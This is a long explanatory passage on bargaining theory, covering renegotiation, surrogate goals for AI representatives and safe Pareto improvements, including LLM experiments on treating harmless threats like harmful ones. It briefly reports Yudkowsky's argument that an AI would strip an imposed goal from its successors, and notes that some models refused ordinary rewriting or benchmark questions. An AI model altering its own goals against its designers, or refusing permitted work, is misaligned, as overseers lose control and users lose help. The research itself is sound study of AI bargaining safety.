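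A version of the painting example without the commission shows why this matters. Suppose changing the dealer's minimum price takes a week, and the delay costs the owner and dealer $5 between them and the buyer another $5. The owner and dealer will lower the minimum only for an offer above $45, since otherwise the delay would cost them at least as much as they gained from the sale. The lowest such offer is $46, which leaves the buyer with a gain of $49 after the cost of the delay.

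If the minimum is $50, the buyer pays it immediately, because the resulting gain of $50 is better than $49. The owner's side gets $50 instead of the $41 that the owner could have got in person, and nobody has to renegotiate. A minimum of $90 would be too high. The buyer would offer $46 and wait, and the owner's side would end up with $41 after the cost of delay. In this example, the owner can raise the minimum above $40 by up to $10, the amount that delay would cost the two sides together. If delay cost nothing, the advantage would disappear.

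Bester and Sákovics find that because renegotiation takes time, it doesn't entirely eliminate the commitment effect. As Gabrielsen and Roth summarise the result, the benefit of delegation survives as long as renegotiation has any positive cost. So a principal can benefit from delegation even if the instructions can be changed, provided that changing them is inconvenient and the principal doesn't ask for too much.

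They also find that the seller always gains from delegation if the players are sufficiently patient. This is surprising because patient players don't mind waiting, which would shrink the advantage in the example above. A possible explanation is that when two sides take turns making offers, their shares depend on how much each side loses from delay relative to the other. An extra delay that falls mainly on one side's low offers can then matter even when everyone is patient. The one-offer example can't capture this, so it helps explain why delay preserves commitment but not how large the gains are.

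In an extension of the model, Bester and Sákovics show that the seller gains less from delegation as it becomes easier to find someone else to trade with. If the buyer could find an equally good painting for $45 by spending $3 on the search, the buyer would go elsewhere rather than pay a minimum of $50.

Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, also find that more contracts between a buyer and a seller are renegotiation-proof once one accounts for the time renegotiation takes. But a contract that survives renegotiation is not necessarily good for everyone. The buyer of the painting pays $50 instead of $41, and would never agree in advance to deal with the intermediary if the owner were available.

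### Punishments that the players would rather cancel

Renegotiation can also undermine threats between players who have no representatives. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, asked what happens to such threats if the players can talk again after someone cheats. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently developed the same basic idea.

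In Farrell and Maskin's Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose they play repeatedly and agree that if either ever defects, both will defect forever. A player who defects then gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round, so anyone who cares enough about the future is better off cooperating.

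The punishment hurts the victim as much as the cheater, so after a defection the victim could suggest that they forget about it and go back to getting 2 each, and the cheater would agree. But if both players expect this, a cheater gets 3 in one round and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat of punishment no longer keeps them cooperating.

In this game, the players can avoid the problem by agreeing that a cheater must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 during the punishment instead of the usual 2, so the victim won't agree to cancel it. The cheater gets −1, but a cheater who refuses and defects gets 0 and faces the same punishment in the next round. If the players value the next round at least a third as much as the current one, the cheater does better to accept the punishment, and the prospect of it is enough to prevent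 cheating. The threat to defect forever requires the same patience. Renegotiation therefore doesn't reduce the scope for cooperation in this game, a result Farrell and Maskin describe as atypical.

They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a continuation that both like less than some other continuation of the same equilibrium. The threat of permanent mutual defection fails this test, because both players would prefer to restart cooperation. The one-sided punishment passes, because the victim prefers it to cooperation and the cheater doesn't.

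Other games leave less room for one-sided punishment. When two patient firms compete on quantity, the threat of retaliation can normally support any division of the monopoly profit that gives both something. Farrell and Maskin show that if the firms can renegotiate, each must get more than a ninth of it. With price competition, each must get almost a third. They also give a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which renegotiation leaves the players with nothing better than they could get in a single round. (In 2019, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of the general conditions and repaired it by making them slightly more demanding. The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation above doesn't depend on it.)

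Lecture notes by Ray (2006), also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give an example in which both players lose. Two players play a game twice, each choosing A, B or C each time. If both choose A they get 4 each, if both choose B they get 3 each, and if both choose C they get 1 each. A player who chooses B against A gets 5, and the other gets 0. Both get 0 from any other combination.

The players would like to choose A in the first round, but each is tempted to choose B. They can remove the temptation by agreeing to play B in the second round if both chose A in the first, and C otherwise. Choosing A then yields 4 + 3 = 7, and choosing B yields 5 + 1 = 6. But if they can talk between the rounds, they will never go through with C, since both prefer B. Choosing B in the first round now yields 5 + 3 = 8, so the best they can do is play B twice, for a total of 6 each. The freedom to talk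 again lowers each player's total by 1, just as the freedom to rewrite the contract cost the owner and the dealer half their income.

Players may not always be willing to forgive past cheating. Farrell and Maskin discuss a proposal by Geir Asheim in which a social norm survives renegotiation and either player can insist on returning to it. If one player forgives the other, the other may cheat again and then call for the norm to be restored. Fear of this can stop them from renegotiating. How much renegotiation weakens a threat therefore depends on what players expect to happen after they set the original plan aside, and there is no agreed theory of those expectations.

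### Renegotiation within a side and between the sides

The owner and the dealer are on the same side and can change their contract without the buyer's consent. Similarly, in the Demand Game, Aliceland might send a general with orders to take the desert, then recall the general on finding that Bobbesia had sent an army too. If Bobbesia expects this, it has less reason to stay home. Renegotiation within one side therefore weakens that side's threat and benefits its opponent.

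Aliceland and Bobbesia could also renegotiate with each other. If both have sent generals with orders to fight, each faces a payoff of −3. Both can do better by replacing their orders with a truce, and neither has to back down alone. This could prevent the losses from a clash without requiring the countries to agree beforehand on who deserves the desert. Computer scientists have since tried to build this kind of renegotiation into bargaining programs.

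A commitment is not automatically safe from renegotiation, because the cost of a clash also gives the parties a reason to avoid one. Anderlini and Felli give an extreme case in a model where bargaining is costly and the parties can reach agreement only by using wasteful punishments against each other. If they can renegotiate to avoid the waste, they never agree, however small the costs of bargaining are.

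The Demand Game has a milder version of the problem. A government that expects a truce to limit its loss from a clash to 1 will demand the desert if it thinks the chance of a rival demand is below 1/2. If it expected no truce, the threshold would be 1/4. Does the prospect of rescue lead the parties to make higher demands, and if so, can they design the rescue to prevent this?

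## Surrogate goals: giving a representative something harmless to lose, 2016 to 2026

A truce that makes a clash less damaging encourages higher demands, because whoever sets the demands has less to lose. A principal could avoid this by using a representative who has as much to lose as before, but whose loss would not matter to the principal. A surrogate goal is a harmless goal given to a representative for this purpose. The idea applies most directly when one party threatens to harm another unless it gets what it wants.

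### Platinum spheres and pieces of paper

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice protects herself by coming to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across is ever made. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice might still pay to stop him. But if she refuses and he makes it, she survives.

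Ideally, a surrogate goal leaves Alice as easy to extort as before, so she pays as often and loses as much money. It removes only the harm that Bob does when she refuses. Baumann doubts that people can change what they care about in this way, but a principal could give an AI representative such a goal from the start.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea. An AI that has a full description of human values also has enough information to work out what humans would most hate. An extortionist could threaten to bring that about, and a faulty AI might pursue it. As a possible patch, the designers could add an item to the AI's values that makes the worst possible event the appearance of a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. An extortionist would then threaten to write that string instead of threatening what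 humans most hate.

Yudkowsky thinks this patch would fail. The AI would realise that anyone would produce the paper only because the AI cares about it, so it would have a reason to leave the goal out of any successor it built. Baumann agrees that an AI might drop its surrogate goal, or protect it with a second one, but thinks a commitment to keep the goal could prevent this. Similarly, the art dealer's minimum price influenced the buyer only if the owner and dealer would not change it later. Baumann adds that an AI which picks the best overall policy in advance and sticks to it could take threats about spheres seriously without changing its goals.

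### Why a rival would choose the harmless threat

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business whose competitor threatens to pay for negative advertisements about it. The surrogate goal is to prevent the competitor from burning its own money.

Suppose the advertisements would cost the rival $200 and do $1,000 of damage to the company. The rival demands money, and the company's AI representative decides whether to pay. The representative is less likely to agree to larger demands. It pays $300 with probability 70%, $400 with probability 60%, and so on. The rival always carries out its threat if the representative refuses.

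If the rival demands $400, it expects to gain 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 200 = $160, and the company expects to lose 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $640. Now suppose the company has its representative respond to a threat to burn $199 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $200 on advertisements.

| Threat behind a $400 demand | Rival expects | Company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $200 on advertisements | +$160.00 | −$640 |
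| Burn $199 | +$160.40 | −$240 |

The rival gains 40 cents by switching to the harmless threat, because it saves a dollar in the 40% of cases where the representative refuses. The company gains $400, because a refusal no longer costs it anything.

The switch also gives the rival almost no reason to demand more. If the rival demands *d* dollars and carrying out the threat costs it *c* dollars, its expected gain is (1 − *d*/1,000)*d* − (*d*/1,000)*c*, which is highest when *d* = (1,000 − *c*)/2. The best demand is therefore $400 with the advertisements and $400.50 with the burning. The representative still acts as though a refusal would cost $1,000, so it is no more likely than before to accept a given demand.

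DiGiovanni defines the behaviour this requires in general terms. A surrogate threat is a threat to cause an outcome that costs the threatener something but does not harm what the target originally cared about. A target's policy is *α*-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. In the example, *α* is 200/199, or about 1.005.

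If *α* were exactly 1, the rival would be indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the advertisements. DiGiovanni solves this by setting *α* slightly above 1, so that the harmless threat takes slightly fewer resources to achieve the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues mention breaking the tie another way, by making the representative give in less often to threats against the original goal. But a rival who overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, would then face a firmer representative and be more likely to end up running the advertisements.

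Both sides have reason to accept the change in advance, and they don't have to agree on how much the company should pay. The company could instead buy the rival off with a fixed sum, but it would first have to estimate how much the rival could otherwise extract. It could also vow never to pay anyone, but that would make the rival worse off. The argument for the surrogate goal depends on the company not telling its representative to bargain harder just because refusals have become harmless.

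Baumann also suggests a more ambitious version, in which the principal would welcome the threatened event. For example, the company might make its representative dread the rival donating to a children's hospital. Whenever the representative refused a demand, the rival would carry out its threat by donating, which would help pay for treatment. But the representative might oppose such donations even when nobody was threatening the company, and Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

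### Convincing the threatener

The rival chooses its threat based on what it believes about the representative. If it doesn't know about the surrogate goal, or thinks the company is bluffing, it will threaten to run the advertisements. The company is then no worse off than under the default, as long as the representative responds to that threat as it would have without the surrogate goal.

Even a little doubt can make the harmless threat unattractive. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the representative would ignore a threat to burn money. It then estimates that a $400 demand has a 54% chance of succeeding, down from 60%. At that demand, it prefers the harmless threat only if it has to burn less than about $122, so *α* has to be at least 1.64. DiGiovanni notes that a higher *α* can compensate threateners for the risk that a surrogate threat won't work.

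Once Alice really dreads platinum spheres, she has a strong reason to keep this secret, because telling people invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests that she announce the change before she makes it. He also suggests that advanced AI systems may be able to check each other's goals by accurately simulating one another.

Other evidence of a surrogate goal may be hard to find. People usually infer what others value from what they do, and they can see Alice trying to stay alive. But she should not spend money hunting for platinum spheres when nobody is threatening her. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners have little reason to believe in a surrogate goal that Alice never acts on, but acting on it to convince them wastes resources.

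One way to avoid the waste is to have the surrogate goal apply only when someone makes a threat. The representative must then recognise threats, which is difficult because a threat can look much like an ordinary offer to trade.

The rival could also threaten to both burn money and run advertisements. To discourage this, Baumann recommends a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If Alice minds large spheres more than small ones, Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere, so he doesn't need to add a death threat.

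### Making threats neither more nor less attractive

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible.

A hostile surrogate goal leaves threateners worse off, so they may punish anyone who adopts one. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because the target cares only about that goal when deciding whether to adopt the surrogate.

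A friendly surrogate goal encourages extortion. Suppose the company's representative treated the burning of $100 as seriously as $200 of advertising. The rival's best demand would rise to $450, and its expected gain would rise from $160 to $202.50. This would cost the company little if the rival was going to threaten it anyway, since the expected payment would rise only from $240 to $247.50. But suppose any threat also exposes the rival to legal risks worth $180. The rival would not have threatened to advertise for an expected gain of $160, but it will threaten to burn money for $202.50, and the company then expects to lose $247.50 instead of nothing.

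A surrogate goal can also stop being neutral as circumstances change. Better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap to produce. Laws matter too, since murder is illegal and making spheres is not. Baumann therefore wants the difficulty and risk of attacking the surrogate goal to rise and fall with those of attacking the original one, perhaps through a rule that picks different surrogate goals in different circumstances. Burning money partly solves this, because burning a dollar always costs a dollar, but the advertisements could still become cheaper or carry new legal risks.

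Surrogate goals are harder to use when several people care about the same thing. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If Alice and her relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. If they all adopt the same one, people whose original goals only partly overlapped may face threats that would otherwise have affected somebody else. Baumann would like surrogate goals to overlap in the same way as the goals they protect, but he doesn't know how people could coordinate on this.

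### When the threatener knows its own costs better

Making the surrogate threat one dollar cheaper than the advertisements is enough to redirect the rival only if the company knows what the rival would pay for the advertisements. If the rival has a friend at an advertising agency and would pay only $150, it will ignore a surrogate threat that costs $199. The company can allow for this by making the surrogate threat even cheaper, but that strengthens the rival's bargaining position.

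Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, works out this trade-off. The rival privately knows how costly each threat would be to carry out, including effects on its reputation, and chooses the cheaper one. The surrogate goal's expected benefit is the probability that the rival carries out a threat, times the harm it would do, times the probability that the harmless threat is the cheaper one. Baumann calculates the cost to the company using the Nash bargaining solution. If the threat is fully credible, each dollar the rival saves on carrying it out raises the company's payment by 50 cents, as in the advertising example.

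In his worked example, the two costs are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Suppose this is $20, the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage, and the rival carries out a threat 40% of the time. The table shows what happens as the company makes the harmless threat cheaper.

| Average saving to the rival | Chance it picks the harmless threat | Expected harm avoided | Expected loss in bargaining |
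|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200 | $6 |
| $20 | 76% | $304 | $12 |
| $40 | 92% | $369 | $21 |
| $60 | 98% | $393 | $30 |
| $80 | 99.8% | $399 | $40 |

The company does best by offering an average saving of about $60. Above that, it loses more from its weaker bargaining position than it gains from the extra reliability. If the advertisements did less damage, the best saving to offer would be smaller. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worth adopting in some cases, but plausibly is when the threatened harm is very large. He holds the number of threats fixed, so his calculation leaves out the extra threats that a friendly surrogate goal might attract.

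The rival may also be unsure how the representative will react to a threat. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) assigns each goal a level of vulnerability that the rival can only estimate. Suppose threatening a goal with vulnerability *x* is worth 1 − 1/*x* to the rival, so each increase in vulnerability adds less value than the last. If the original goal's vulnerability is known to be 4, threatening it is worth 0.75. If the surrogate goal's vulnerability is equally likely to be 2 or 8, it averages 5, but threatening it is worth only about 0.69, so the rival prefers to threaten the original goal. To attract the threat, the company would have to raise both possible values in proportion until their average exceeded 6.25. Uncertainty can instead make the surrogate goal a more attractive target if the rival cares mainly about the chance of a very large concession, and Baumann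 says it is unclear which case is more realistic.

### Trying it on language models

A representative with a surrogate goal has to respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do this in 101 scenarios that GPT-4 had drafted and people had checked. In one, a fraudulent firm orders a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The firm threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in the default version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

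The models only had to decide whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often they did. A model that gives in to the threat of rumours 25% of the time should give in to the threat of burning equally often. Matching a rate like this is harder than learning to always give in or always refuse.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to correct both tendencies, so they partly created the default behaviour in the experiment.

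They then compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it, in a separate conversation, as an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount. In a third conversation, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten threat.
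- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 71 of the scenarios does the rewriting.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The separate conversations are there because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in.

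Fine-tuning matched the default responses most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. A good method should not change the models' behaviour in these scenarios.

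| Method | Match with default responses to threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores did not suffer. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it leaves a model's response unchanged whenever the first step detects no threat to burn money.

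How accurate a representative must be depends on how the threatener would respond to its errors. Oesterheld and colleagues measure accuracy by the average squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, and a value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Even that gap could matter in the advertising example. If the representative paid a $400 demand 57% of the time, instead of 60%, when the rival threatened to burn $199, the rival would expect about $142 from this threat and would go back to the advertisements, which are worth $160. To prevent this while the demand stayed at $400, the company would have to lower the cost of the harmless threat to about $158. The squared measure also treats giving in too often and giving in too rarely as equally bad, although only giving in too rarely drives the rival back to the original target.

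The experiment had no threateners who could choose between threats. It therefore shows that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that a rival would notice this, believe it and change targets. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, and newer ones might do better with a simple prompt.

Real disputes also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. A company facing negative advertisements might run positive ones in reply, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money is. A threat may also draw in a third party whom burning money would not affect. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing whether a rival has any reason to switch.

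A rival would also need to know that the representative will keep working the same way. The company could delete the rewriting step after announcing it, and its representative would then ignore threats to burn money. A rival that can't check which version it faces has little more reason to trust the announcement than a firm has to trust a competitor's description of a secret contract.

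## Safe Pareto improvements: telling representatives to play a different game, 2021 to 2022

A company can adopt a surrogate goal by itself, because only its rival is making threats. In the Demand Game, each country threatens the other, and both may carry out their threats. In work presented at a conference in 2021 and published more fully in a journal in 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way for both countries to replace war with something harmless without changing their bargaining positions. Neither country has to predict how the dispute would otherwise end.

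### Principals who cannot predict their own representatives

In the full story of the desert, the parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia each appoint a commission to decide what to do, led by Alice and Bob respectively. Each parliament could order its commission to send the army, but it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own, so by default it tells the commission to make whatever demands seem best for the country. The instructions are public and binding. Alice and Bob then choose at the same time, and neither can make further commitments or appoint a representative.

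Most research on principals and agents is about how to control an agent who wants something different from the principal. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that Alice and Bob want whatever their instructions reward. The parliaments' difficulty is that they don't know what Alice and Bob will decide.

If the parliaments could put probabilities on the outcomes, they might negotiate a replacement. For example, if both expected the commissions to play the randomised equilibrium, both would accept a coin toss for the desert. But a parliament that expects the other side to back down will value the default at 2 and refuse, and a parliament that doesn't know what to expect can't tell whether the coin toss is an improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments are unable or unwilling to form such probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who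 distinguished it from measurable risk. This assumption is natural here because a parliament that could work out how the game would go would have less reason to appoint a commission.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for changes that leave every principal at least as well off however the representatives would have played. Let Γ stand for the original game and Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives reach when their principals tell them to play it. The principals can instead tell them to play a *subset game* Γˢ, which contains only some of the original actions and can attach different payoffs to the outcomes. The principals' true payoffs, written **u**, stay the same. The subset game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, with certainty,

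**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) for every principal.

The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing strictly better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest thinking of a principal who has several models of how the representatives reason. In one model, Alice always demands and Bob always backs down; in another, both randomise. An SPI does at least as well as the default "with certainty" if it does so under every model the principal considers possible. A strict SPI also does better under at least one model, so the principal can accept it without knowing which model is right, just as a player can reject a strictly dominated action without knowing what the opponent will do. The result may still be bad, since a country that would have lost the desert by default can still lose it under an SPI.

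The definition also rules out the arbitrator from the small version of the Demand Game. The arbitrator made no outcome worse but changed what the countries chose, and an SPI has to improve on the default after any such change in behaviour.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an SPI is easy to find. Representatives left to themselves will both defect, so telling both to cooperate is certain to help both principals. An SPI is harder to find in the desert example because nobody knows which outcome it has to improve on.

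DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change of strategies that can never leave a player worse off. In one of their examples, two parties who would go to war over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead. Each side is as likely to win the territory in the lottery as it would be in the war, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

### A clash between leaders instead of armies

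In the full Demand Game, each country can act without an army either by sending only its leader to claim the desert or by making no claim.

| | Bobbesia: armed demand | Bobbesia: armed restraint | Bobbesia: unarmed demand | Bobbesia: unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: armed demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: armed restraint** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
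| **Aliceland: unarmed demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: unarmed restraint** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, in which case the invader gets 5 and the victim gets −5. Both armed actions therefore strictly dominate both unarmed ones, and by default the commissions will choose only between the armed ones. But if both countries were unarmed and both sent their leaders to claim the desert, there would be no war, and each would get 1.

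Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments tell both commissions to choose only between the unarmed actions and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. A parliament could do this by paying its commission according to the payoffs in the middle column below.

| What the commissions do without armies | Payoffs in their instructions | True payoffs of the countries |
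|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Alice demands, Bob refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, this is the same choice as before. Demanding can win the desert, but it is terrible if the other side demands too. If each commission would have demanded with probability 1/4 in the original game, it should do so again. The two will still clash with probability 1/16, but a clash now gives each country a payoff of 1 instead of −3. That raises each country's expected payoff by 4 × 1/16 = 0.25, from 0.75 to 1.

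The clash between leaders works much like burning money in the advertising example, except that both sides change what their representatives fear.

If the parliaments only banned armies and let the commissions use the true payoffs, both commissions would demand, and each country would always get 1. Demanding would strictly dominate, as it did with the arbitrator, because a clash that pays 1 is better than backing down for 0. The next table compares the two changes under several assumptions about what the commissions would have done by default.

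| How the commissions would have played | Default | Unarmed, with a clash valued at −3 | Unarmed, with true payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands, Bob refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Alice refrains, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Each demands with probability 1/4 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The change in the last column isn't safe, because a country that would have won the desert gets 1 instead of 2. A parliament that expected to win could reasonably refuse it, even though it always avoids war and many people would call it fair. The same parliament loses nothing by agreeing to the version in which the commissions dread a clash, and it expects to gain if it thinks there is any chance of war.

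### Matching the outcomes of two games

The argument so far assumes that the commissions would behave in the unarmed game as they would have behaved in the armed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this assumption precise with what they call an outcome correspondence. For each outcome of the original game, it lists the outcomes that could occur in the changed game if the original would have ended that way. In symbols, Γ ∼Φ Γ′ means that the changed game's outcome, Π(Γ′), is certain to be in Φ(Π(Γ)), the list for the original game's outcome.

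A list can be empty, which means that the representatives would never reach that outcome in the original game. If every list contains all the outcomes of the new game, the claim is always true but gives the principals no information. Correspondences can run in either direction between two games. They can also be combined, so a correspondence from one game to a second and another from the second to a third give a correspondence from the first to the third.

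A correspondence is Pareto-improving if every outcome on its lists is at least as good for every principal as the original outcome it would replace. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a subset game is an SPI exactly when there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from the original game to it.

For the proof, first suppose that such a correspondence holds. Whatever outcome the representatives would have reached in the original game, they now reach one on its list, and every outcome on that list is at least as good for all the principals. Conversely, suppose that the subset game is known to be an SPI. For each original outcome, let its list contain every outcome of the subset game that all the principals like at least as much. The outcome that the representatives reach in the subset game must then be on the list for the outcome it replaces, because an SPI guarantees that it is at least as good.

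The second half of the proof is almost circular, since it builds the lists from the guarantee. The first half is the useful one, because it means that principals who can justify a suitable correspondence don't need to know which outcome they are replacing. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone outside the game who decides which game others will play. That person may be able to tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting the result of either.

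The theorem doesn't say where the correspondences come from. For that, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about representatives.

**Elimination.** Representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game does not change how they play. Removing an action may make others dominated, so the principals can apply this repeatedly.

Game theorists rarely question this assumption when players meet once and choose independently. It can fail if the representatives can make their own commitments or play repeatedly, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

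The assumption can't cover actions that are only weakly dominated, meaning that some other action is never worse and sometimes better. The order in which one removes strictly dominated actions doesn't affect the result, but the order can matter for weakly dominated actions. In some games, two orders of removal each leave a single outcome, but not the same one. An assumption that allowed both orders would imply that the representatives reach neither outcome.

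Two games are **isomorphic** if renaming actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. For example, multiplying all of Aliceland's payoffs by ten and adding three does not change what Alice should do. Representatives are assumed to play two isomorphic games in matching ways if neither game contains strictly dominated actions.

When the actions can be matched in more than one way, the assumption requires representatives to follow only one of the matchings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock gives the same game. If representatives had to follow that renaming, any who played rock would also have to play paper in the same game. The principals don't need to know which matching their representatives follow, because if one is Pareto-improving, they all are.

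With these assumptions, the proof for the Demand Game takes three steps.

1. The unarmed actions are strictly dominated in the original game. By elimination, the commissions would play it exactly as they would play the smaller game with only the armed actions. Each outcome between armed countries corresponds to itself, and every other outcome has an empty list.
2. The smaller game is isomorphic to the game in the new instructions. An armed demand becomes an unarmed demand, armed restraint becomes unarmed restraint, and all the payoffs in the instructions are the same as before. By the isomorphism assumption, the commissions go to war in the original game exactly when their leaders clash in the new one, and the other three outcomes match up in the same way.
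3. Together, these links give a correspondence from the original game to the new one. In true payoffs, it replaces −3 each with 1 each and leaves the other outcomes between armed countries unchanged. It is therefore Pareto-improving, so by the theorem the new game is an SPI. If the commissions had any chance of going to war, the SPI is strict.

The proof needs the unarmed actions, even though neither commission would use them by default. If each country had only its two armed actions, matching the game with itself would only rearrange its four outcomes, so moving war to a better place in the table would move some other outcome to a worse one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that when no action can be eliminated, instructions of this kind can't produce an SPI, except in a game where the principals can simply order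 an outcome that everyone likes at least as much as all the others. The countries therefore need a harmless way to clash as well as a harmful one, and the harmless one has to be something they would never choose by default.

### How far the assumptions can be trusted

To show that the two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that Alice and Bob each own a book. Each page describes a game without strictly dominated actions and recommends a move. Every such game is isomorphic to exactly one in the book. To play a game, Alice crosses out the strictly dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, and translates the recommended move back into the original game. Bob does the same with his book.

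Representatives who play like this satisfy both assumptions. Alice's book can differ from Bob's, so their moves may still lead to war. The moves may also be bad, because the assumptions require the representatives to be consistent across games but require very little skill.

Real negotiators may not be this consistent. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on focal points, outcomes that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, such as the names of the options. Suppose everyone remembers that Bobbesia's army withdrew from the last border dispute and knows that Bobbesia's president likes to walk into disputed territory in person. Both commissions might then expect Alice to demand and Bob to refrain in the armed game, but expect the reverse in the unarmed game. Aliceland would then get 0 instead of 2, even though the payoffs in the two sets of instructions match.

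Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects how people play, it belongs in the description of the game. The isomorphism assumption would then apply to the two versions of the dispute only if the parliaments could translate the context along with the actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't formalise this, and assume that nothing outside the payoffs affects the decision. Their reply is reasonable, but it defends the assumption by making it apply to fewer cases. The parliaments must still judge whether the armed and unarmed disputes are alike in every way that Alice and Bob would notice.

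The commissions must also take their instructions seriously. If Alice cares more about oil than about her pay, she will see that a clash between leaders is harmless and make her demand. For this reason, one method in the experiments that tested surrogate goals on language models hid the fact that a threat was harmless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that the other side seems to need a great deal of insight into how a representative makes decisions to be sure that it is following altered payoffs.

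A parliament that does have probabilities can work out how much doubt about the assumptions it should tolerate, and the more confident it is of winning, the less it should tolerate. If Aliceland's parliament thinks there is a 98% chance that Bobbesia would back down and a 2% chance of war, it expects 1.90 from the default and 1.98 from the SPI. But if the assumptions fail and both commissions demand the desert because they know a clash is harmless, Aliceland gets 1. The parliament should therefore refuse the SPI if it thinks the chance of this is above about 8%. If it instead thought the chance of war was 25%, the default would be worth 0.75, and it should accept the SPI even if it were certain that both commissions would demand the desert.

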